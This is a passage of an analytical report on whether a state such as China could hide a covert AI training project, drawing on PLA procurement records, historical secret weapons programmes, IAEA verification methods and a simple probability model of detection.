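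Companies that reported no state ownership made up 243 of the 338. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But state-owned companies received about 63% of the stated value of the 338's contracts, because their contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership.

The group also included 51 universities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence links, had rated 29 of them high or very high risk and 14 medium or low risk, and had not rated the other eight. An analyst who watched only the universities rated high or very high risk would have missed 22 of the 51.

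McFaul and colleagues caution that the award notices exclude classified purchases and that many of the companies that appear private almost certainly have state ties they do not report. They also say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused the pattern.

These contracts are far too small to pay for a frontier training project. At the server price of $35,000 per chip used earlier, an average contract with one of the apparently private companies would buy about five chips. All the contracts with a stated value total $535.5 million over two years, enough for about 15,000 chips if the PLA had bought nothing else. A large covert project would have to get its computing power some other way, possibly through contracts awarded by private invitation. McFaul and colleagues explain that companies that do well in public tenders can go on to win such contracts. The published awards may therefore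 help a foreign intelligence service list likely suppliers to secret projects, even though they don't reveal the projects.

Requests for proposals reveal more about purpose than award notices do. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul) examined thousands of PLA requests from the same two years. The PLA wanted AI for many uses, including supporting commanders' decisions, improving sensors and combining data from different sources.

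### From supplier to military user

In the CSET study, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden is the best example of a private supplier whose product outsiders can trace to its military user. A former deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute in Chengdu founded the company in 2016. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in it, and it signed cooperation agreements with defence organisations. It then sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has used it for reconnaissance around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a non-state-owned company supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

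Japan's defence ministry publishes photographs of Chinese military aircraft that fly near the country's islands, including the TB-001 reconnaissance drone. Such drones have to fly where others can photograph them. An AI model that plans operations or looks for flaws in foreign software would leave no such evidence of its user, because it can stay on a computer with no outside connection.

Purchases of AI chips are harder to trace to their final users. A Chinese university with deep ties to the PLA bought Nvidia H200 chips in October, Reuters reported (Baptista, 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*). It ordered two cards from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $125,000), according to News Made Clear's *Blacklisted Chinese university announces deal for Nvidia AI chips* (2026). The purchase notice gives the seller, the buyer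 and the price, but the university's name alone does not show which of its laboratories will use the chips or for whom.

### The Pentagon's list and the companies' denials

The US government has tried to name the companies involved. In 2021, Congress told the Defense Department to list Chinese companies that the military controls or that contribute to China's defence industry. The June 2026 update to this "1260H list" added 65 entities (17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries) and removed 10, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The list now has 188 entities. Alibaba and Baidu have joined Tencent, which the department added in 2025, so the list covers three of China's leading AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that a version naming Alibaba and Baidu appeared in February, but the department withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

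Alibaba says it is neither a military company nor part of any military-civil fusion strategy, according to the state-run Global Times' *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag* (2026). Baidu has also rejected its place on the US defense department's 1260H list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba and the drug-services company WuXi AppTec sued the department in June. In October a federal judge blocked a ban on Pentagon business with companies that lobby for Alibaba, but postponed deciding whether to remove Alibaba from the list, according to Morningstar's *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge* (2026).

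Neither the listing nor the denial is good evidence of what Alibaba's data centres are doing. The Defense Department can list a company for indirect links. Its case against WuXi AppTec, for example, includes indirect ownership by the state commission that also owns China's two largest grid companies, according to Associated Press' *Alibaba sues the U.S. Defense Department* (2026). A company with a classified Chinese contract could not lawfully admit to it, so an outsider would expect Alibaba to deny military work whether or not it did any.

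The lawsuits may be more informative because the department has to defend its evidence. In 2021 a judge found its case against the phone maker Xiaomi too weak under an earlier law, and the department took Xiaomi off the list. In 2025 another judge rejected several of its arguments against the drone maker DJI but upheld the listing, partly because DJI's technology has military uses.

### Does the policy work as written?

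Chinese officials have complained for years about how poorly the policy works. The 2016–2020 plan that CSET translated listed weak coordination between departments, unclear criteria for transferring technology and insufficient incentives. In 2017 Xi told officials to challenge "vested interests". Tang cites a 2019 warning in the PLA's own newspaper that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions. By 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the certification of suppliers. Tang regards the new green channels as a sign that the obstacles persist, since a system that already let civilian companies in would not need special routes.

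Large companies have good reasons to stay away from military work. Alibaba could lose American investors and partners over its listing, and US sanctions can cut a company off from foreign chips. An average contract of $170,000 would hardly make up for that. Small companies may see it differently. McFaul and colleagues note that registered military suppliers can get subsidies and that sales without open competition can be more profitable. The policy may therefore work best with small companies that have few chips, while a covert training project would need the large ones. The state could order a large company to take part, but the staff would have less reason to be loyal than if they had wanted the contract.

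Wider participation also means more people know what the PLA is buying. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts in the CSET study and 1,560 won one, so more than 2,200 unsuccessful bidders would have seen at least some of the PLA's requirements. The true number of bidders is higher, because each notice names only the three most competitive.

A covert project could avoid this by using one or two trusted companies and holding no tender. It would then look much like a classified contract in any other country. Military-civil fusion would still make the project harder to pick out. Well over a thousand organisations sell AI to the PLA, so finding that a company has military customers is weak evidence that it is running a secret project.

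### How might China handle a very capable model?

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) uses three fictional stories about a future Z.ai model to consider what Beijing would do if a Chinese company matched Claude Mythos. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

In the first story, Z.ai lets anyone download the model within hours of announcing it, and officials tighten the rules for later models. In the second, ministries and state-owned companies such as State Grid get the model first, then trusted technology companies, and eventually the public gets a version with strong safeguards. In the third, the state keeps the full model for its own use, including defence, while Z.ai releases a deliberately weakened version and continues to look like an ordinary company. Other developers hand over computing power, and researchers on the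 government side are vetted and surrender their passports.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Near-total secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

Irene Zhang considers secrecy the most likely outcome and argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Satellite images reveal too little about the chips inside a building, and one more training run would not stand out when so many companies are training models. Zhang also points to China's secret nuclear weapons and satellite programmes. The main difficulty is people, because China's top AI researchers are a small, close-knit group and many have experience abroad. Zhang therefore expects the state to absorb part of an existing company rather than build a new secret laboratory.

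The other three doubt that the state would go so far. Jordan thinks Xi learned from an earlier crackdown on technology companies that he cannot rely on the state itself to produce such breakthroughs. Lily similarly points to the success of private companies. Aqib notes that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close official scrutiny. But Reuters had reported that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

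The four estimates for near-total secrecy average about 23%, but they are informed guesses by colleagues who had been debating the question with one another. Zhang also says outsiders would not find out if it happened, so the forecast may be impossible to check. Even in the third story, parts of the key meeting leak to Reuters and foreign governments start suffering cyberattacks. A rival would still know where Z.ai was and roughly what computers it had, but not how capable the best model was, which might matter more. In the second story, a rival would also lack that knowledge while only ministries and selected companies had access.

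### The American version

The United States has most of the same arrangements but no one name that covers them all. According to ChinaTalk, companies now effectively need White House approval before releasing their most capable models. Amazon has run a classified cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2014 under a CIA contract worth up to $600 million. In 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, which cover secret and top-secret data. In 2025 the department signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each $200 million ceiling is more than a third of the combined value of all the Chinese contracts whose value McFaul and colleagues could determine.

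The national laboratories also connect private companies to secret work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan, a machine for classified weapons simulations, ranked first on the Top500 list of supercomputers in November 2024. The government discloses El Capitan's location, speed and general purpose and keeps only the calculations secret, whereas Chinese centres have stopped submitting their leading machines to the list.

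Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to prioritize government orders. President Biden used the act in 2023 to require reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its terms, and in March it sued over the department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to refuse the PLA in public, and it would have little hope of challenging the PLA in a Chinese court.

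Rivals learn a good deal from such disputes. When IBM lost the CIA's cloud contract to Amazon in 2013, it protested to the government's auditors, and the case went on to a federal court that published its reasoning. In 2018, journalists learned that Google was helping the military analyse drone video with AI, although Google was working through a smaller contractor. Thousands of Google's employees signed a letter of protest, and the company let the contract lapse. Congress must also approve funding for such work, so some members and their staff must know about it, even when the budget figures are classified.

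Secret cooperation with American companies is still possible. In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with surveillance orders and challenged them in a court that meets in secret. It lost in 2008 and could not tell its customers. Documents released in 2014 showed that the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The surveillance programme, PRISM, began in 2007, grew to include nine companies and stayed secret until 2013, when it was leaked by Snowden, who worked at the National Security Agency and not at any of the companies.

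## How were earlier secret state programmes found?

PRISM stayed secret for about six years, until one insider leaked it. Other governments have hidden factories, reactors and tens of thousands of staff for longer. Six such programmes offer the best available evidence of which detection channels work against a state trying to hide something. Five made or were meant to make material for nuclear weapons. Three of those five are enrichment programmes, which raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The sixth programme, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, developed biological weapons in what looked like civilian institutes.

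In the table, a programme counts as discovered once a rival intelligence service, or inspectors using rivals' information, had good grounds for knowing its purpose, so a photograph of an unexplained building is not enough.

| Programme | State cover | Size | Start to discovery | What broke the secret | Earlier signs | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | An army engineering district with a bland name, closed towns | About 130,000 people at its peak, $2 billion | About 1 year (1942–43), by the Soviet Union | Agents among the scientists | Germany never recognised the programme | August 1945 |
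| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | A civilian drug and vaccine organisation | Part of a network of nearly 50 institutes and plants | 16 years (1973–89) | A defector | Rivals greatly underestimated the effort | 1992 |
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Iraq | The name "Petrochemical-3", a plant with no visible defences | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers in the whole nuclear programme | 9 years (1982–91) | A defector, and inspectors after a lost war | Analysts mistook the main plant for something else | 1991 |
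| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | A front company, buried halls | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | 2 years or less (2000–02) | Not published | Inspectors missed research that began in 1985 | August 2002 |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | 3 years or less (2006–09) | Not published in detail | The tunnels had several possible uses | September 2009 |
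| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | A canyon, false walls and a false roof | One reactor | 6 years (2001–07) | Photographs taken inside | Analysts noticed North Korean contacts but not their purpose | April 2008 |

The Iranian dates are the least certain. Iran says it chose the Fordow site in 2007, but satellite images show construction there from 2006 and some earlier work. No government has said exactly when its analysts understood what either plant was for.

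### Agents, a defector and an exile group

The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was under way, but Germany never understood what the Americans were building. By mid-1943 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, was reviewing stolen material on American research. Flyorov had already inferred from the silence of the journals that the Americans were working on a bomb, but agents such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs could supply methods and designs. Germany's leading physicists had concluded in 1942 that nobody could make a bomb in time to affect the war, and when ten of them heard about Hiroshima as prisoners in England, some at first refused to believe it. American secrecy was the same towards both countries, but only the Soviet Union had sympathisers among the scientists.

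The Soviet Union's Biopreparat lasted far longer. The Spectator (1993) dates its research system to 1973, a year after the country signed a treaty banning biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and plants that worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the agriculture and health ministries. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, according to the University of Maryland (2013). He described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

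Even Pasechnik knew only part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Nobody had told him directly what his institute was for, so he worked it out from top-secret documents. He learned that the work broke a treaty only after he had defected. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to hear about high-level decisions, but learned some of what they were missing from military scientists while working or relaxing with them. Need-to-know rules therefore limited what one defector could reveal, but did not keep the programme's existence or purpose secret.

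Rivals had a strong clue as early as 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but scientists outside government argued about the explanation for more than a decade. Even confirming a weapons accident would have exposed only one military site, not the much larger network behind civilian institutes.

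The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, is often credited with finding Iran's Natanz plant, whose existence it announced in August 2002. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, argued in 2006 that the group had not discovered the plant and that American intelligence already knew about it. Fordow, built into a mountain on a military base, is more like the hidden data centres that worry AI analysts. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched it for several years, but that such a site could have had several uses early in its construction. They could see the digging, but the site's location on a military base helped to delay an answer about its purpose.

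### Found late: Iraq's electromagnetic plant

Iraq began its secret enrichment work after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what they and other inspectors found there after the 1991 Gulf War, and value the whole nuclear programme at $5–10 billion. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, counts ten major installations and more than 20 factories that contributed to the programme.

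Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and made the most progress with electromagnetic separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply, so the machine can collect the two kinds separately. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, in the Manhattan Project, and Iraqi engineers started from declassified American reports.

Hardly anyone expected Iraq to use calutrons. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts had discounted them because they had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s. Trade monitoring was also less effective against calutrons, because their components were ordinary items that any research laboratory could buy. A European foundry cast the large iron magnet cores in a rough form that gave no hint of their use, and Iraqi plants did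 the final machining. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, hiding the purpose of purchases from suppliers was critical to the programme's secrecy.

The main plant was at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad. It cost an estimated $2–3 billion and had a 175 MW substation, with underground cables to the buildings that held its transformers. It looked unimportant because it had no air defences or rings of fences. Inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

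During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or missile factory. An American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying out equipment. This convinced planners that the site mattered, although they still did not know what it was, and heavy bombers destroyed it.

The first UN inspection team reached Tarmiya in May 1991 and ruled out both explanations. While the team was in Iraq, an engineer fled the country and described a huge electromagnetic project, which helped explain the layout of the buildings. On 28 June inspectors arrived without notice at a military transport compound west of Baghdad. Guards kept them out but let some of them climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks driving away into the desert. Other inspectors drove round the site and photographed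 the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Most of the cargo had come from Tarmiya.

By then eight of the 70 planned separators had run, and Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced only about 600 grams of slightly enriched uranium. At full capacity the plant could have made enough material for one or two bombs a year. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough for its first bomb. No detection channel had exposed the programme in peacetime, and it was discovered before Iraq had a bomb only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost a war.

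Davis and Kay say that governments, international inspectors and independent experts all made a major intelligence error by neglecting electromagnetic separation. The experts had judged the method by its performance in the 1940s and had not considered how modern electronics could make it more reliable. Analysts could see Tarmiya, whose power supply was as large as that of a site with 100,000 H100s, but they misread it because they had a fixed idea of what an enrichment plant would look like. The CIA had done better with the Urals grid in the 1950s, when it already suspected what it was measuring. An analyst looking for AI projects could make a similar mistake by assuming that a rival needs the best Nvidia chips in one enormous building, and so overlook a project that uses slower domestic chips in several ordinary ones.

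Iraq had also built early versions of the machines at Tuwaitha, its declared nuclear research centre, while international inspectors were visiting the reactors there. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, not the rest of the site.

### Found just in time: Al Kibar

Syria's reactor shows how several weak clues can lead to a discovery. American officials set out the sequence in April 2008 in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*. They had information about contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists going back to about 1997, though they understood the early reports only in hindsight. By 2003 they judged that the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know where any work was taking place. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria.

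Analysts then searched satellite images of the region and found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates. It looked finished from the outside and had no visible signs of a reactor, such as a large power supply, ventilation or cooling system. The building stood in a canyon, and the builders had added thin outer walls and a light roof to hide a shape that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

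In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground over time, inside and outside the building. They showed the reactor vessel under construction and the building before the false walls went up. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in these photographs to those in the satellite images to make sure that both sets showed the same place.

The officials would not say where the photographs came from. INSS's *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* (2018), by David Siman-Tov and Amos Yadlin, credits operations in Europe by Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with helping to confirm the suspicion that Syria was building a reactor. Yadlin headed Israeli military intelligence at the time of the attack. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* says the head of Mossad briefed the US national security adviser on the reactor in April 2007. Israeli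 aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

Israelis still disagree about whether they found Syria's reactor early. Yadlin and Siman-Tov call the reactor a surprise but not an intelligence failure, since Israel found it before it had produced any plutonium. They admit that work on Iran had taken priority over Syria. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's strike on Syria's nuclear plant* quotes Tamir Pardo, Mossad's deputy director at the time, as saying that Syria had spent years building the reactor "under our noses". Ynetnews' *SAO: Late reactor discovery a 'serious intelligence failure'* reports that Israel's state comptroller also found serious flaws in the intelligence agencies' work.

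One side is measuring how long detection took, and the other how much time was left to act. Six years is slow for finding a reactor in a neighbouring country. But what a government can do about a discovery depends on how far the project still has to go, and Israel had just enough time. American officials believed that the reactor could have started at any point from August 2007, although weeks or months of testing were likely.

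In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, claimed that satellites would soon have been enough to identify the reactor. He said the site was already a suspicious target and that new cooling pipes to the river would have left little doubt by spring 2007. Lewis, who runs Arms Control Wonk, is wary of such a flattering account from the agency. The pipes would certainly have helped, but they appeared only months before the reactor was ready. Without the photographs, there would have been less time to act and more room for argument.

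At the time of the strike, the American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it, and low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They believed it was meant for weapons because they could see no other use for the plutonium, but they had found neither a plant to extract the plutonium nor any work on a bomb. Even with photographs from inside the building, they still had to infer part of the wider programme's purpose.

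### Which channels worked

Agents and defectors exposed the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat, and a defector did much to explain Iraq's programme. Satellites found or monitored buildings at Tarmiya, Fordow and Al Kibar, but for some time analysts could not tell from the images what the buildings were for. Photographs from inside the building settled the question at Al Kibar.

Trade monitoring did badly in Iraq, even against items that governments were supposed to control. Inspectors found special steel and machine tools for centrifuges that Iraq had obtained from a wide range of Western suppliers. A foreign partner was more of a weakness for Syria at Al Kibar, because analysts following North Korea's nuclear staff had a reason to look at Syria. Lewis asks whether Syria might have kept its secret better without the North Koreans. A country that can build what it needs with its own people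 and factories, as China increasingly can in AI, gives rivals fewer foreign suppliers and partners to trace.

States also revealed several programmes by how they reacted when someone disturbed the sites. After the rockets hit Tarmiya, Iraq hurriedly removed equipment. After the Israeli strike, Syria demolished the rest of its reactor, exposing heavy concrete structures inside that matched the photographs.

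The record may exaggerate the importance of human sources. Historians can find a defector's memoir much more easily than evidence of a broken code, because governments rarely disclose intercepted messages. The officials who briefed reporters on Al Kibar refused to discuss sources or methods, though Hayden says that nearly every form of intelligence contributed.

### Rivals usually knew before the public

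The Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project roughly two years before President Truman announced the bomb. Britain and the United States knew about Biopreparat from 1989 and at first complained in private. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to keep up the cover story. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the existence of an offensive programme in 1992, but Russian officials later denied it again.

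American officials stayed silent for seven months after the strike on Al Kibar because they feared publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. They had told only 22 members of Congress by October 2007. Israel did not acknowledge the strike until 2018.

A rival may therefore know about a covert AI project without saying so, as the US military probably did with China's missile silos. The lack of a public accusation is weak evidence that a project has stayed hidden, and it doesn't suggest that no project exists. Iraq is the exception, because UN inspectors worked openly and reported their findings within weeks.

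### The programmes nobody found

It is tempting to read a detection rate from six discoveries, but the table contains only programmes that somebody eventually exposed. The rate would be:

detection rate = programmes found ÷ (programmes found + programmes never found)

Nobody knows how many comparable programmes escaped notice. The detection rate would be 75% if two did and 33% if twelve did, and the table would be the same in either case.

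The times to discovery also leave out programmes that are still hidden. The median for the six cases is about four and a half years, using the upper limits for the Iranian plants. If two more programmes had each stayed hidden for 20 years so far, including them would raise the median to seven and a half years. The six are famous cases rather than a random sample, so they also leave out small projects that a government quietly abandoned.

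There is reason to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain unknown. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, both of which require others to know about the weapons. New leaders also sometimes reveal old secrets. South Africa, for example, announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs.

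These reasons apply less well to AI. A government could use a secret model to find flaws in a rival's software or to speed up weapons research, and would gain more if the rival did not know. The government might still want to show the model off for prestige, but it could do that without revealing where or when the model was trained.

### How nuclear inspectors look for undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civilian nuclear work, has had to deal with hidden sites for decades. Under the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors verify it. Negotiators designed this system in the early 1970s for declared sites. They assumed, among other things, that national intelligence services would find and report any secret ones.

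IAEA safeguards did not detect secret nuclear facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. After the Iraqi facilities were discovered, the IAEA drafted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which many states have since adopted. It requires them to declare related activities such as centrifuge manufacturing. It also lets inspectors visit almost any location, normally at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect samples that a laboratory can check for particles of uranium or plutonium.

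Baker divides the search into two tasks: finding a suspicious place and identifying it. Sampling is very good for the second task but far too slow for searching a country. To find places, the IAEA relies mainly on tips from national intelligence services, which Baker considers irreplaceable. The agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four states, and in three of them such tips were the main or only reason it began. Working with intelligence services was a large change of policy for the agency, whose directors, Davis and Kay recall, refused to do so before 1991.

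Intelligence services also need the inspectors, because other countries know that a government accusing a rival on the basis of secret sources may be mistaken or lying. Inspectors can provide evidence that third parties will accept.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a state's reports with inspectors' measurements and other information, including what states volunteer about one another. An automated system collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and ranks them by likely relevance. Analysts responsible for particular countries then correct the entries, which usually takes them between five minutes and an hour a day.

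Comparing these sources can expose a lie. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that blocks radiation, to shield hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the strike on Al Kibar.

The IAEA is slow to evaluate states for undeclared nuclear activities. In 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency had not finished evaluating 60 of them. The Additional Protocol has no known major failure, but Baker calls it nearly untested, because almost no state is known to have pursued a nuclear weapon while bound by one.

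Krawec suggests building a public version of the collection system for AI and rates this as highly feasible, because it needs no government's permission. It would help most with countries that publish a lot, and less with China, where closed databases and blocked websites already hamper researchers. There is also no AI inspectorate that an intelligence service could pass a tip to.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

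Nuclear work leaves material behind. The IAEA found uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites, and Iran struggled to explain its activities there. Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI. Once a training run has finished, the operator can erase the records and use the same chips for weather forecasts, and swabbing a server would not show what it had computed. The international network of about 300 stations built to detect nuclear explosions also picked up all six of North Korea's known tests, but AI development has no comparable event to detect.

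Innocent explanations are also harder to rule out for a large data centre than they were for Al Kibar. Analysts considered whether Al Kibar might be a power station or a water treatment plant, and ruled out each alternative because the site lacked the right equipment. Most large data centres are innocent, and a secret project would need almost exactly the same equipment as they do.

In other respects, AI development is easier to find than a nuclear programme. Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges probably needed less than a megawatt, while a site with 100,000 H100s draws well over a hundred times as much. The chip supply chain is also much more concentrated than the one for uranium and nuclear equipment, and a state can't buy an H100 as a rough casting and finish it in a local workshop, as it can with some nuclear parts. But neither difference guarantees detection. Analysts misidentified Tarmiya despite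 its 175 MW substation, and a state with its own chip plants need not import finished chips.

Biopreparat may be a better guide to how a secret AI project would be found than any of the nuclear programmes. Its equipment had civilian uses, its institutes had a plausible public purpose, and outsiders learned what the work was for mainly from the people who did it. An AI project would use far more electricity than those institutes, so its buildings would be easier to notice, but it might employ fewer people who knew the secret. Iraq's nuclear programme had 27,000 staff, more than 20 times the number of contributors Google credited for Gemini.

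Iraq could build a bomb programme on a method from the 1940s, and enriched uranium remains usable for centuries, but AI hardware becomes outdated quickly. If the computing used for leading models keeps growing about fourfold a year, a hidden cluster that matched the leaders when it opened would be roughly 16 times too small two years later. To keep up, the state would have to go on buying chips and adding power, and every expansion would give rivals another chance to notice. But if the project needs to succeed only once, a two-year training run like the one in Parshall's example could finish in less time than rivals took to understand Al Kibar, Tarmiya or Biopreparat.

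## How large an AI project could a state hide, and for how long?

Past weapons programmes give no reliable odds for hiding an AI project, partly because nobody knows how many such programmes rivals missed. A simple model, which extends the earlier calculation for three independent channels, can at least show what the odds depend on. If channel i has a probability pᵢ of exposing the project in a given year:

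chance of escape = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This table uses invented probabilities to compare a company hiding a large project from its own government with a state hiding the same project from a rival.

| Channel | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Power | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Chips | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Public records | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of escape for one year | About 4% | About 33% |

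The state's project is nearly nine times as likely to escape detection. Control of the power company contributes most, multiplying the chance by 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5). Control of public records multiplies it by 1.8 and domestic chip production by 1.6. The state has much less of an advantage against satellites, a factor of only 1.2.

Even so, the state fails to hide its project for a full year two times out of three. If the odds stay the same every year, its chance of hiding the project for three years is 0.33 × 0.33 × 0.33, or about 3.5%. The company's chance is about 1 in 19,000.

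### Changing the assumptions

The result for the state depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check.

| Change to the state's case | Escapes for one year | Escapes for three years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 33% | 3.5% |
| Satellites have a 90% chance of exposing the project | 5.5% | 0.02% |
| The other four channels fail together | 48% | 11% |
| Some projects are much better hidden than others | 33% | 11% |
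| Discovery is as slow as for past programmes | 86% | 63% |

When rivals have one strong way to detect the project, blocking the others does little to hide it. If satellites have a 90% chance of exposing the project, its chance of staying hidden is at most 10%, however well the state controls the grid, the chip plants and its own staff. A well-placed spy would have a similar effect.

The project is harder to detect if the channels that could expose it tend to fail together, as they may if a single security service guards them all. Power, chips, people and public records have a combined 45% chance of exposing the project if they are independent. If the weaker three succeed only when the strongest does, the combined chance for all four falls to 20%, and the state escapes detection almost half the time.

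A project's chances of staying hidden may also be linked from year to year. Suppose half of all such projects have a 60% chance of staying hidden each year, and the other half less than 6%. The average in the first year is still 33%, but 11% stay hidden for three years, because those that survive the first year are mostly the well-hidden ones. An observer who has found nothing for two years should therefore not assume that the chance of discovery in the third year is the same as in the first.

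The last row is based on six earlier programmes, which rivals took a median of about four and a half years to expose. That corresponds to a 14% chance of discovery per year. This figure could be too low for AI, since a large cluster is in some ways easier to notice, or too high, since it leaves out programmes that nobody found. The results for three years range from almost zero to 63%, so the model is much better for comparing cases than for predicting how long a real project would last.

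### How long must the secret last?

A state may not need three years, because a very long training run loses to one that starts later. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an existing formula for the longest run worth doing:

longest useful run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in chip value for money + growth in software efficiency + growth in spending)

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. At present, computing per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year, the efficiency of training methods threefold and spending on leading models 3.5-fold, so the longest useful run is about four and a half months. If a strict international agreement slowed yearly growth to 6%, 50% and 3% respectively, the longest useful run would be 740 days, as in Parshall's example.

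An agreement that slows AI progress would thus give a cheat a reason to train for longer, but would also require it to stay hidden for longer. With the invented figures for a state, a run of four and a half months has a 66% chance of going unnoticed, and a run of 740 days has about a 10% chance. If the state first has to spend a year building the site, those chances fall to about 22% and 3%. Working secretly inside an existing data centre avoids that year of construction.

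If the project's value depends on the rival not knowing about it, the state has to keep it hidden after training ends, for as long as it uses the model. Running a capable model for thousands of military or intelligence users also takes chips and electricity, and more people know about the project than during training.

### Published estimates of size

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers cannot fully rule out a state hiding sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and one of 100,000 could perform ten times as much.

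This range describes what observers cannot rule out, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate the chance that such a site exists or would survive for a given time. They also caution that active concealment needs more study and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research doesn't reflect.

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction, in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to control new AI chips, locate the existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides can audit. The agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, until 2040.

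In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the whole world at the start of 2029. That amount is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is larger. The supporting analysis estimates that if China competently diverted chips for a year before the deal, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

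| What the number describes | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
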